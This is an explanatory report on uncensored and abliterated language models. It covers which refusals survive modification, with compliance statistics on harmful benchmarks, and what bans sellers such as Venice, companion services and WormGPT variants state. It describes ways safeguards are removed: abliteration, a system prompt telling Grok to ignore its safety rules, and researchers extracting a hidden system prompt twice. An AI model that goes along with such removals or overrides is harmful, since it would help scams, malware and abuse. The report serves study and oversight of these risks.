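A disclaimer and a licence condition serve different purposes. When Hartford tells users that they are responsible for what they do with Dolphin, he is trying to avoid blame. Users cannot violate that statement, because it does not require or forbid anything. A licence condition limits the permission to use or copy something, and a person who ignores it may be infringing copyright or breaking a contract. How far copyright protects model weights is unsettled, so even a clearly written condition may be hard to enforce in court.

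Licence conditions influence makers who work in public under their own names. Hartford limited the first Dolphin to non-commercial use because he built it on Meta's original Llama model, which came with that restriction. He promised to base later versions on models that businesses could use, and the next one used Llama 2. He allowed any use of Dolphin-2.9.2 that complied with the licence of the Alibaba model it was built on.

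The original developers set these conditions, and a card can give users the wrong impression of them. Dolphin 3.0 is based on Llama 3.1, and its strictest ban comes from Meta's licence for that model, which prohibits uses including child exploitation and human trafficking. Users who read on the Dolphin card that they decide the guidelines may not realise that Meta's rules still apply.

A model file runs the same with or without its card, and nothing in it checks whether the user has a licence. To enforce a condition, the rights owner has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible, and complain to the hosting site or go to court. This is realistic against a company with a public website, although Lin and colleagues examined web applications built on uncensored models and found that many get away with breaches. It is close to impossible against someone using a model privately at home.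 The WizardLM card quoted earlier comes from a copy under another person's account, and it still carries Hartford's warnings only because the uploader left them there.

The dispute over Heretic shows how much work it can take to establish a breach. HauhauCS described the method behind the models as private and never publicly named the tool. After the tool's project pages disappeared, investigators recovered six of its eight known releases from a download server that still had the files. They could then compare its code with Heretic's line by line, but they still had to assume that HauhauCS had used this tool to make the published models.

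Weidmann wanted to make Heretic just as hard to erase. In a post for the Heretic Project, he worried that almost all models made with the tool were on Hugging Face, and that he was the only person who could change the official code. He asked for ideas for keeping the code and models available if American sites removed them. The project later put its official releases on a peer-to-peer network, where anyone can store a copy and pass it on.

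## Refusals that remain without anyone choosing them

In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that a Dolphin model built on Mistral would not explain how to make an illegal drug. Hartford replied that his training examples contained no refusals, but that he could not undo the base model's tendencies without training it on many unethical answers, "a step I am unwilling to take". The user suspected Hartford's examples instead, because the base Mistral model seemed to continue any text, but neither of them tested either explanation.

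Hartford had not trained the model to refuse this question, but the user could not have known that from the reply. Without any decision by its publisher, an uncensored model can refuse because the modification was incomplete, give a useless answer because it never learned the material, or avoid certain words because its training made them unlikely.

### What modified models still refuse

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. He drafted the requests with DeepSeek R1 and edited them by hand. They covered harmful instructions, prejudice, misinformation, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and breaches of EU or Chinese rules. Sokhansanj avoided the best-known test sets in case makers of uncensored models had trained on them.

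GPT-5 judged the replies, counting full or partial help as compliance. Sokhansanj also labelled 300 replies by hand. GPT-5 agreed with 99.7% of these labels on whether the model had complied, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed with only 68.3%, so a different judge could have produced very different results. Sokhansanj also edited the requests and defined the categories, so the agreement shows that GPT-5 applied those definitions as intended but doesn't show whether other people would draw the line in the same place.

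The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. This is only a rough before-and-after comparison, because the five unmodified models did not include the originals of most of the 20 modified ones. Compliance also varied widely within each group. One unmodified model, a 14B version of DeepSeek R1, complied with 39% of the requests, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. The most compliant modified model answered nearly every request.

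The study counted the remaining 20% of the modified models' replies as non-compliance. About 3% of all replies were empty or nonsensical, so at most about 17% were refusals.

Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for online scams, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving prejudice. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may not prioritize the ones about prejudice. If so, these refusals remain through neglect rather than choice, but the makers were not asked about this in the study.

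The remaining refusals also varied with the original developer's country. Modified versions of Western models complied more often with requests that break Chinese rules than with those that break EU rules. Modified DeepSeek models did the reverse, complying with 74% of requests that break Chinese rules and 80% of those that break EU rules. This pattern is consistent with some of the original training surviving, though each figure is based on only a few models.

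*Gemma 4 12B Unified* offers a cleaner comparison because all 12 modified versions it reviews come from the same Google model. The reviewer gave each 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and had another AI model judge the replies. The table shows the share of requests answered by the original and by the ten versions whose makers had tried to remove refusals by abliteration. The "middle" column shows the median of the ten.

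| Type of request | Requests | Original | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 67 | 10% | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 28% | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Other harmful content | 22 | 0% | 36% | 86% | 96% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 56 | 0% | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| Other illegal activity | 65 | 5% | 19% | 66% | 99% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 24% | 54% | 96% |
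| Copyright | 100 | 56% | 24% | 54% | 77% |

Nine of the ten versions answered about 90% or more of the hacking requests, while refusals to harass people were more likely to remain. There were only 25 harassment requests, though, so each one changes a version's refusal rate by four percentage points. Sokhansanj found a similar pattern, with refusals of requests involving prejudice persisting more than refusals of requests involving fraud.

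Refusals vary more by maker than by subject. Two makers began with the same model, but one's version answered 18% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and the other's answered all of them. A user who tried only the first might conclude that its maker had chosen to block requests about weapons.

### Safety training that outlasts the modification

How much refusal remains also depends on how the original developer trained the model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after modification. Four were ordinary open-weight models. The other six were experimental versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion weights, and differed in the safety measures applied during the first stage of training.

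The developers of these versions had four measures available. They could filter out text that a classifier rated as unsafe, rewrite unsafe passages to be educational or cautionary, tag text as harmful, or add dialogues in which a request is refused. They used none of these measures for one version, all four for another, and some of them for the rest.

Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply was a refusal. Two people also labelled the replies to ten of the prompts. They agreed with each other in 195 of 200 cases, and GPT-5 matched them more closely than any other judge.

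The version that combined filtering with rewriting refused harmful prompts most often before modification but answered many of them afterwards. Adding tags made its refusals much more durable, and adding refusal dialogues also helped. The version with all four measures changed least and still refused most harmful prompts. How often a model refuses before modification therefore doesn't reliably predict how many of its refusals will remain.

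Agnihotri and colleagues think combined measures spread safety through the model, whereas a single measure concentrates it in one place, where it is easy to remove. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment counted refusals without checking where in the model they came from.

Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, GLM-4 lost some, and Qwen3 lost none. The Qwen3 result probably reflects the modification more than the model, since some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test were modified versions of Qwen3. All the experimental versions were very small by current standards, and the study does not break down its results by type of harm.

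### Material the model never learned

A model can also fail to help because it doesn't know the answer. If the developer kept a subject out of the training data, removing the refusals will not teach it to the model. The model may then reply with generalities or invent something, and a user could easily mistake this for a polite refusal.

The copyright requests in the Gemma comparison show how a test can mistake a failed attempt for a refusal. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* counted a reply as compliance only if it contained actual lines from the song or book, so a model that tried to recite the lyrics and got them wrong was recorded as refusing. Six of the ten abliterated versions scored lower on compliance than the original, but some of them may have tried to comply and remembered the text badly.

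Developers of image models filter training data to defend against CSAM. They can avoid websites known to host it, compare files with databases of known material, and remove adult content. But a model trained on filtered data may still be able to produce such images, because models can combine things they have only seen separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this with harmless subjects. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could still combine the two.

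Creţu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used glasses as a harmless stand-in. Models could still generate children wearing glasses after the team had removed 94% of the images of children from the training data. Anyone with the weights can also train a model on whatever the developer left out. Leaving material out may make a model less capable, but it does not reliably stop the model from generating that material, and someone who publishes a modified version cannot know how thoroughly the original developer filtered the data.

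### Words a model avoids

A model may answer a question and still avoid the most charged words. In 2026, the website Morgin.ai published *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*, which tried to measure this. The team had trained an uncensored model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, because they wanted to bet on which words she would use at briefings, but the model kept softening her language.

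A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. The team calls the difference between the probability a charged word should get and the probability the model gives it the "flinch". In an invented example, a word that should get a probability of 20% gets only 2%, so the model uses it one-tenth as often as it should. *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a summary of the article, quotes its statement that a model "can duck a charged word without refusing". Removing refusals may therefore leave the flinch unchanged.

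The team measured seven pretrained models from five labs. Pretrained models have not yet learned to refuse requests. Models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety gave charged words only a fraction of the probability that models trained on open data did.

It is hard to decide what probability a word should have. The team used the open-data models as the standard, but those models reflect their own training text. A model trained on web pages full of insults will assign insults a high probability, but that doesn't make the probability correct. The models also differ in age, size and training languages, any of which could change the probability they assign to a word.

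One of the article's examples is a sentence about a family facing immediate deportation without any legal recourse. After "immediate", Pythia, an open-data model, preferred "deportation", while Alibaba's Qwen preferred "financial". "Financial" makes no sense in the full sentence, but the models predict each word only from the words before it, and "immediate financial hardship" would have been a normal continuation. Qwen's preference may reflect avoidance of a political word, or it may reflect a different prediction of how the sentence would end.

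A good control would be to repeat the measurement with neutral words, such as the names of foods. If the filtered models also gave "cauliflower" a lower probability than the open-data models did, the difference would have little to do with safety. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

The comparison does not establish that safety filtering causes the flinch, though the flinch is plausible and would explain why an uncensored model can sound oddly mild. The comparison also looks only at single words, not at whether a model helps with a request. A model could avoid a slur while giving complete instructions for a crime, and a test like Sokhansanj's would count that as compliance.

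### Whether some refusals last longer

Models distinguish between kinds of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity just before its answer could be used to identify ten types of harmful request. For each type, the researchers calculated how often a request of that type would score higher than a request of another type; guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 89% for harassment to 97% for hate, with 95% for suicide and self-harm. In principle, then, a modification could remove refusals on one subject and leave those on another.

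That a model can tell two harms apart does not mean it refuses them by separate routes. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied what is specific to each of 11 types of harm in three models. They first compared each model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on closely matched harmless ones. This gave a direction for each type of harm, *v*, and a general direction for all of them together, *g*. They then subtracted the general part from each type:

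remainder = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*

Here *g* has length one, and *v* · *g* measures how much of *v* lies along the general direction. The remainder distinguishes a particular harm, such as child abuse, from harm in general. The team added this remainder to harmless requests to see whether the models would judge them harmful or refuse them.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effect on what the models judged harmful. The remainder for child abuse had a smaller effect. The 11 types ranked in almost the same order in all three models, but their effect on refusals varied more. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time, while the one for illegal activity raised that rate by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

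If refusals about child abuse depend mostly on the general signal, removing that signal might remove them along with other refusals, so it may be wrong to assume that they survive by themselves. This is only a guess, because Park and colleagues added signals to unmodified models and did not remove refusals. Their child abuse category also includes neglect and emotional abuse, so it is much broader than CSAM.

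Strong refusals do not necessarily survive when a model is modified. The original Gemma model refused every request about chemical and biological weapons, yet half of the abliterated versions answered more than 90% of them. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, child sexual exploitation and suicide or self-harm drew the strongest refusals from nearly every family of models. Those models were unmodified, so the result does not show whether these refusals would remain in uncensored versions.

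How well refusals survive modification also varies with the model and the tool. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models. After modification, the newer release kept from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more. With one group of methods, the newer Gemma model kept more refusals on requests for malicious code but fewer on public test sets. A ranking of harms by how well their refusals survive could easily change with the next release.

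### The legal limits on testing for CSAM

No published study appears to measure whether models still refuse to produce CSAM after they are modified. Neither Sokhansanj's categories nor the seven in the Gemma comparison include CSAM, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not separate harms by type.

The law is one reason. Kale and colleagues, who write mainly about images and US law, explain that deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for a safety test. There is no standard test set because researchers may not possess the material, so developers test harmless substitutes or skip the subject. Reporting hotlines may hold CSAM to help remove it and identify victims, but they may not generate it to examine a model. Law enforcement may do so, but often lacks the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests securely.

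More testing is possible with text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes child safety tests that the developer limited to text and to subjects it could legally examine, including grooming, sextortion and encouragement of abuse. The developer worked with child safety specialists and also tested legitimate requests, such as parents asking how to recognise grooming. Researchers with legal advice might be able to run a similar test on modified models, but the Beam report covers only the developer's own model.

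These limits also affect anyone who wants to check a maker's promise. An uncensored image model may have a deliberate block on CSAM, a refusal left over from the original model, or nothing at all. A customer in the United States who tests the model to find out risks committing a crime.

### Telling inherited refusals from chosen ones

For most other subjects, a tester can narrow down why a refusal remains by sending the same request to the original model and to several makers' versions of it. The request should be legal for the tester to make, and it helps to ask it several times in different words, because a single refusal may be chance.

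| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original answers, and the modified version refuses | The maker added a refusal, or the modification damaged the model |
| The original and every modified version refuse | An inherited refusal that is hard to remove |
| Every version tries to answer and fails | Missing knowledge |
| One maker's version refuses, and the others answer | An incomplete removal or a deliberate exception |

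The last row is the hardest to interpret, but a model's answers on other subjects can help. The Gemma version that answered only 18% of requests about chemical and biological weapons also answered just 19% of those about other illegal activity and 24% of those about harassment. This pattern of refusals across many subjects suggests an incomplete removal. It fits the reviewer's explanation, an outdated release of the tool, better than it fits a rule about weapons.

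A version by the maker Ilya626, by contrast, answered 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, compared with seven for the original, but none about harassment and only two of 56 about chemical and biological weapons. These results match Ilya626's stated aim of getting the model to answer cybersecurity requests while leaving its other refusals in place.

Ilya626 also made a more general uncensored version, which answered 79.5% of all requests but refused all three that asked it to persuade someone to commit suicide. Asked to comment, Ilya626 told the reviewer, "I intentionally excluded several categories because I saw no useful application for them." Ilya626 didn't name the categories, so it is unclear whether suicide was one of them. If it was, the original developer created the refusal and Ilya626 chose to keep it. Ilya626 added that a few dozen examples would usually be enough to remove the remaining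 refusals.

Without that comment, nobody comparing the replies could have known whether the omission was deliberate, so a tester should also look for a written policy that names the subject.

Asking a model why it refused does not establish whether its maker chose the refusal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that the reasons models give for their output do not reliably explain their behaviour, however confident they sound. An uncensored model that cites its "guidelines" may be repeating a phrase from the original developer's training, even if its new maker has no guidelines.

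Most of this procedure cannot be used for CSAM, because the comparison itself could be illegal. Outsiders have to rely on what makers and sellers say they forbid, and on any evidence that they enforce those bans.

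## What sellers of unrestricted chatbots forbid

A seller who runs an uncensored model on its own computers can block requests that the model would otherwise fulfill. Customers cannot remove the block because they do not have the model's weights. This applies both to registered companies and to criminals who sell access over the messaging app Telegram. Some sellers block a few subjects, and others advertise that they block nothing.

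### How a seller adds a ban

The easiest way to block a subject is to forbid it in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The ban applies from the next conversation, but only if the model follows it. Makers of uncensored models have trained or edited them to go along with the user, so a customer who argues may well get around the ban.

It is harder to get past a filter by arguing, because a filter is a separate program that takes no part in the conversation. It is usually a smaller model that sorts text or pictures into permitted and forbidden. The seller can run it on the request before the chatbot receives it, or on the result before the customer does. Checking the result also catches requests worded to sound harmless. All filters make mistakes, though, and a strict one annoys paying customers by blocking lawful requests.

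Terms of service let a seller close the account of a customer who breaks them, but they do not block any replies. The seller has to notice the breach first, which is difficult for a company that promises not to keep conversations. Closing an account also achieves little if the customer can open another in a few minutes.

The system prompt can also loosen a model's restrictions. Venice.ai and some criminal sellers use it to instruct cautious models to answer everything.

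### What Venice advertises

Venice is the main lawful example of a company selling unrestricted chatbots. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, compares the company's work to the separation of church and state. When the interviewer Chris asked him in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds* (2025) how Venice balances free speech with the ethical use of AI, Voorhees rejected the idea that there was anything to balance. He said that speech with a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim". Someone might later do harm with the result, but he thought this was no more reason to limit a chatbot than to limit a pencil.

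The argument works well for opinions and fiction but less well for instructions, because a pencil can't provide instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. It also has no obvious exception for a sexual story about a child, since only the user and the machine take part in writing it, though Venice does not follow the argument that far in practice.

Venice still advertises text and images "without restrictive content policies" in *Introduction*, the opening page of its technical documentation as of late November 2026. The same page lists separate labels that Venice's software can attach to results that violate the company's content policies, results that violate its policies for adult image models, and images that contain minors. Further down, Venice describes its policies as "more permissive" than OpenAI's, which is more accurate than the opening claim.

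### What Venice blocks in images

Venice checks images against its terms of service. In June 2026, it explained in *Generate Images* that one label marks an image that "does not meet Venice terms of service". The explanation does not list the forbidden subjects.

Venice evidently allows adult content. According to *Image generation*, a Venice guide from the same month, the service blurs adult images by default, but every customer who connects their own software to it can turn off the blur with one setting. The guide also recommends particular models for adult images.

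Venice treats children in such images differently. Around the end of 2025, a customer complained in *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only* that the company was rejecting many requests. According to the error message, the model was "tuned for adult content and cannot generate images that may include children". The customer objected that the prompts explicitly described adults and worked with every other model.

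This is the best available evidence that Venice enforces a ban, because the customer quotes the message and was complaining about the block. It also suggests that when a model is tuned for adult content, Venice refuses any request that might produce an image of a child, and accepts that this will block some requests for images of adults. Venice has no reason to stop ordinary image models from making pictures of children, since most such pictures are harmless. The message is about a year old, but Venice's documentation still had a separate label for adult image models in November 2026.

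Other blocks on the site come from other companies, because Venice also sells access to video models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, which have strict rules of their own. *Why are my videos being blocked?*, a help page Jack wrote around early 2026, tells customers that the models' developers are responsible for blocked videos, "not Venice". Venice inherits these restrictions much as an uncensored model keeps refusals from its original developer, except that Venice cannot edit them out.

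Customers sometimes cannot tell whose rule blocked their request. In about April 2026, a subscriber who edits film covers complained in *Learn the difference between mainstream photo editing and stop blocking content* that Venice had rejected a 1991 film's cover as a policy violation, although it showed no nudity. Policies vary between the editing models on the site, so the rule may have been Venice's or a supplier's.

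### What Venice blocks in text

There is much less evidence on text, mainly an anonymous complaint from about autumn 2025, *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*. The user wrote that Venice's standing instructions prohibited sexually explicit content involving minors and told the models to deny requests "inciting or involving violence". The user therefore thought Venice was misrepresenting its service. The user accepted that content involving minors "may remain restricted" but wanted Venice to permit everything else.

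The complaint does not quote the instructions or explain how the user obtained them. If the user asked the chatbot for them, its answer may be fabricated. The user may also have paraphrased a narrower rule, since a ban on everything "involving violence" would rule out most crime novels, which would be strange for a company that promotes creative freedom.

Venice, by contrast, says its default instructions are meant to ensure "uncensored and natural model responses". In March 2025, someone named Jack, apparently the employee who writes the help pages, told a user in *More consistant System Prompt Influence* that the company had changed its system prompts because people had reported censorship by models from Mistral and Alibaba. The complaint could still be right, since the same instructions could tell a model to answer freely and still exclude two subjects.

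Even if the instructions contained a ban, customers may be able to remove it. In *What is God Mode?*, Jack explains that they can edit the system prompt, and programmers can turn off Venice's default instructions. The title of the complaint alleges that some instructions remain even then. If that is true, Venice prevents customers from changing part of the system prompt. Otherwise, they can remove any ban it contains.

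Venice's "safe" mode does not seem to filter text. *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a user's proposal to add a text filter, describes the existing mode as one that hides adult images. Venice could have a separate filter for its strictest rules, but its documentation does not describe one for chat.

### Accounts, and what applies now

Venice can ban customers. *이미지 생성 (OpenAI 호환 API)*, a July 2026 reference page on generating images, includes an error code for accounts Venice has "banned or deleted", but it doesn't list reasons for a ban. Voorhees told Chris that the company stores no prompts or replies on its servers, so it would have to catch most breaches of its rules as they happen. Venice also lets people pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account, so someone it had banned could presumably come back with a new wallet.

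Venice also does little to control who signs up. In August 2026, AirDroid, which sells parental controls, tested the sign-up page. Google asked for a parent's permission when the tester signed in with a young child's account, but Venice accepted an email address and password without an age check. AirDroid has a financial interest in parents being worried, but its test is easy to repeat.

Venice has more ways to moderate what customers publish. Its *Changelog* (2026) for August lists a new button for reporting content and a notice for customers whose published chatbot agents fail a moderation review, but neither helps with private conversations.

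As of late November 2026, Venice's rules on images are reasonably well documented. Customers can switch off the blur, but not the restriction on children in adult models. The only evidence for the alleged ban on violence in text is one complaint from about a year ago, which is not enough to list it as a current rule. Venice's advertising is also not enough to conclude that it has no rules for text.

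### Companion and roleplay services

Services that sell romantic companions or roleplay depend more than most on removing sexual restrictions, so they have to decide which ones to keep. For the Fortune article *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders. Most of those building uncensored chatbots said Meta's open-weight Llama models were essential to their work.

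Some of the services screened for scenarios involving minors. The reporters also found six services whose chatbots had produced or allowed disturbing material, mostly sexual roleplay involving minors and in one case a joke about genocide. All six founders said they already had safeguards or planned to add them. In response to the reporters' evidence, one said his team was "working really hard on fixing these" and added that even the industry's leaders were failing.

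Founders who said they "plan" a safeguard had no ban in place yet, and they were answering a journalist who had just shown them the failures. Their answers reveal what they were willing to defend in public, and none of them argued that sexual roleplay about minors should be allowed.

The founder of another service did argue for it. He told Weiss and Sternlicht that he did not moderate the prompts behind users' roleplay but "heavily" moderated the pictures advertising each character. The reporters still found many sexually explicit pictures. He compared his site to an archive of fan fiction and said it was good if people who wanted such material could have it without involving a real child. He was making Voorhees's argument about victims, but without an exception for children, at least in text.

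Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai, thought such chatbots might protect real children but said it was too early for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, who studies online child abuse at the University of New Haven, feared they would make abuse more accessible. The founder had a financial interest in his answer, since his site was earning more than $1 million a year. His example shows that even this ban, the most common among sellers, is not universal.

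Latitude has a much clearer rule for AI Dungeon, its game in which players write a story with a language model. As of 2026, Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* says the filter's only intended trigger is content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The word "intended" implies that other stories sometimes set it off by mistake. Latitude does not say how often this happens or how much forbidden content gets through.

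### The WormGPT case

WormGPT, the best-known chatbot for criminals, also came to forbid certain subjects. It appeared in the summer of 2023 on HackForums, an online market for hacking tools. A seller calling himself Last promised it would let customers "do all sorts of illegal stuff", but disclaimed responsibility if they did "bad stuff" with it. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000.

In July, the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a false invoice. This type of scam, in which the sender impersonates a manager or supplier, is called business email compromise. SlashNext found the email persuasive and publicised it, but some readers of a later article thought it had the usual signs of a scam.

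At the end of July, WormGPT's sellers complained about the coverage on their Telegram channel. "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" they wrote, using the hackers' term for criminal work. The channel was originally called "blackhatgpt", which the sellers now described as a joke.

The journalist Brian Krebs then used Last's old usernames to identify him as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. Morais agreed to talk, and Krebs on Security (2023) reported on 8 August that he said about 200 customers had paid for the service and that he had done roughly a third of the work himself. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights.

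Morais said that WormGPT now prohibited anything related to murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child pornography, financial crime and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. He was also working on a block for fraudulent business emails. He admitted that customers could still get these emails, but said they would be incomplete "most of the times". He wanted people to see WormGPT as an uncensored AI that helped the security community, and said he was returning to lawful work after years of selling criminal tools.

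His forum posts did not fit this account. In late July, Last told a potential customer that malware written by WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus software. He had also begun advertising on Exploit, which Krebs describes as a far more serious crime forum. Morais said he had been adding the bans in "the last weeks", so he was restricting the service and promoting its malware at about the same time.

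### Sincerity and fear of exposure

Some of Morais's bans, such as the one on discussing kidnapping, would have driven away few customers, because people bought WormGPT to write malware and fraudulent emails. His bans on ransomware and financial crime are better evidence of sincerity because they would have turned away the customers he had attracted. He also volunteered that the block on business email fraud did not fully work, which he would probably have kept quiet if he cared only about his image.

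But Morais did not list malware in general, which was the product's main attraction. A ban on ransomware alone is also easy to get around. A reader commented on the Krebs on Security article that a customer could ask for a program that encrypts files and deletes the originals, without mentioning ransom. To block that request, a filter would have had to recognise the purpose behind an ordinary programming task. Krebs reports no tests of the bans, so the only evidence that they worked is Morais's own claim.

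The timing suggests that fear of exposure was the stronger motive. Morais began describing the service as respectable after the bad press in July, and someone deleted the original advertisement. According to Information Security Buzz, WormGPT then shut down in August, after Krebs identified Morais. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also attributes the closure to publicity. A seller who had turned to lawful security work might have continued under his own name, although the name WormGPT would have made that difficult.

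Fear explains some items better than others. Morais may have felt real disgust at child abuse but no objection to malware, which he had sold for years. Although he drew up the list under pressure, it could still reflect which subjects he was most willing to give up.

### WormGPT's successors

Sellers kept using the name after the original service closed, but apparently without its list of bans. In June 2025, Information Security Buzz reported on two newer versions that researchers at the security company Cato Networks had examined. A seller called xzin0vich launched the first in October 2024, and a seller called keanu launched the second in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram, where the first had about 7,500 subscribers.

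The researchers questioned the chatbots until their answers revealed which models they ran on. Xzin0vich was using Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Keanu was sending customers' requests to xAI's Grok, with a system prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules. Both produced fraudulent emails and code for stealing passwords. xAI could have cut keanu off because Grok ran on xAI's computers, but Mistral has no such control over a copy of Mixtral.

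The article mentions no forbidden subject at either service. After the researchers extracted the system prompt, Keanu added a rule against revealing it, but they extracted it again. This was the seller's only known rule, and it protected his own business. It failed because it relied on the model to follow it, and a ban on a harmful subject might fail for the same reason.

Around 27 September 2025, sellers began advertising another version, WormGPT 4. Its website offered "an AI without boundaries" for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. Customers could also get the full source code. If the sellers later added a ban, a buyer with the code could probably remove it.

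Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and got a working script for encrypting a victim's files, along with a ransom note. It also tested KawaiiGPT, a free rival that appeared in July 2025 and claimed more than 500 registered users. KawaiiGPT wrote a fraudulent bank email and scripts for breaking into other computers on a network and stealing emails. Unit 42 reports no refusals from either chatbot, but all the requests it describes concerned cybercrime, so the results do not show how the chatbots would respond to a question about suicide or child abuse.

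WormGPT is no longer a single product. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems, a security company, told Information Security Buzz that criminals use the name for many unrelated chatbots, much as Americans call any paper tissue a Kleenex. Some of the advertised chatbots probably do not exist and are offered only to cheat other criminals. Sellers promise "no limits" to attract buyers, so there is as much reason to doubt that promise as to doubt a promised ban.

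### The wider market in August 2025

Lin and colleagues give the broadest picture of what people build with these models. They searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 applications using 543 language models, 173 of them uncensored. The 52 web applications whose licences they checked came from this search. They also found 229 applications on the programming site GitHub, most of them offering general uncensored chat.

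The web applications offered erotic roleplay and stories, uncensored conversation, and help with hacking and malicious code. One companion service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Some applications also offered sexual roleplay about children, so the founder in the Fortune article was not the only exception.

Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on underground forums, mostly about erotic roleplay, malicious code and hacking. They count adult roleplay and storytelling among the four "cybercriminal activities" they study, although erotic roleplay between adults is legal in many places. Their totals are therefore a better guide to the size of the uncensored market than to the amount of crime in it.

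Uncensored models are also easy to find, so any one seller's ban has limited effect. A third of the uncensored models the team found on Hugging Face were also hosted on five other platforms. A customer whose use is forbidden by one seller can go to another or run a model at home, which takes more effort but involves no seller.

### Which sellers state a ban

A lawful company that wants business customers benefits from announcing a ban, even if it enforces the ban poorly, while a seller on a crime forum benefits from denying that it has one. Because either statement may be misleading, the table separates what each seller has stated from the evidence that the ban works. "None reported" means that the researchers and journalists who examined a service mention no forbidden subject, though the service may still have one. The entry for Abliteration, the start-up that sells a modified GLM-5.3, relies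 on the press report described earlier.

| Seller | Stated ban | Evidence of enforcement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, images | Images that break its terms; images that may include children, on adult models | A customer quotes the block message; documentation lists warning labels | Message about late 2025; labels November 2026 |
| Venice, text | Sexual content about minors and requests for violence, according to one user | None found; customers can switch off the default instructions | Complaint about autumn 2025; switch November 2026 |
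| Abliteration | Text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm | A press report says the model withholds it | 2026 |
| AI Dungeon | Sexual exploitation of children | Latitude describes a filter but gives no results | 2026 |
| Six companion and roleplay services | Safeguards in place or planned against "troubling scenarios" | Reporters found failures | January 2024 |
| One other roleplay service | None on users' prompts; moderation of advertising pictures | Reporters found many explicit pictures | January 2024 |
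| Original WormGPT | Murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child pornography, ransomware, financial crime | Only the maker's word; he still advertised malware | August 2023, closed soon afterwards |
| WormGPT version by xzin0vich | None reported | It wrote fraudulent emails and malicious code | Launched October 2024, report June 2025 |
| WormGPT version by keanu | None reported on harmful subjects; a rule against revealing its instructions | Researchers extracted the instructions twice | Launched February 2025, report June 2025 |
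| WormGPT 4 | None; advertises "an AI without boundaries" | It wrote ransomware and a ransom note | On sale from September 2025 |
| KawaiiGPT | None reported | It wrote a fraudulent email and attack scripts | July to November 2025 |

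## Rules of hosting sites and user communities

A customer refused by one seller can download a model instead, usually from one of a few hosting sites. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, while Civitai specialises in image and video models, many of them sexual. Each site's rules apply to everyone who uploads a model there, whatever the maker wrote on the model card.

### What Hugging Face forbids

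Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record in an archive of companies' terms, lists no changes up to 21 October 2026.

The policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or was created without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, it also forbids revealing other people's private information and infringing intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes another clause, which bans malicious code and content designed to damage or break into computer systems. The same clause bans cryptomining and offering rewards for "likes", so part of the list protects the company more than the public.

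The list does not include pornography involving consenting adults. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value of the company's rules and applies it both to what users see and to how content represents people. By that standard, a sexual picture of an invented adult is acceptable if viewers know what they are opening, but it is unacceptable to post one of a real woman who never agreed to it.

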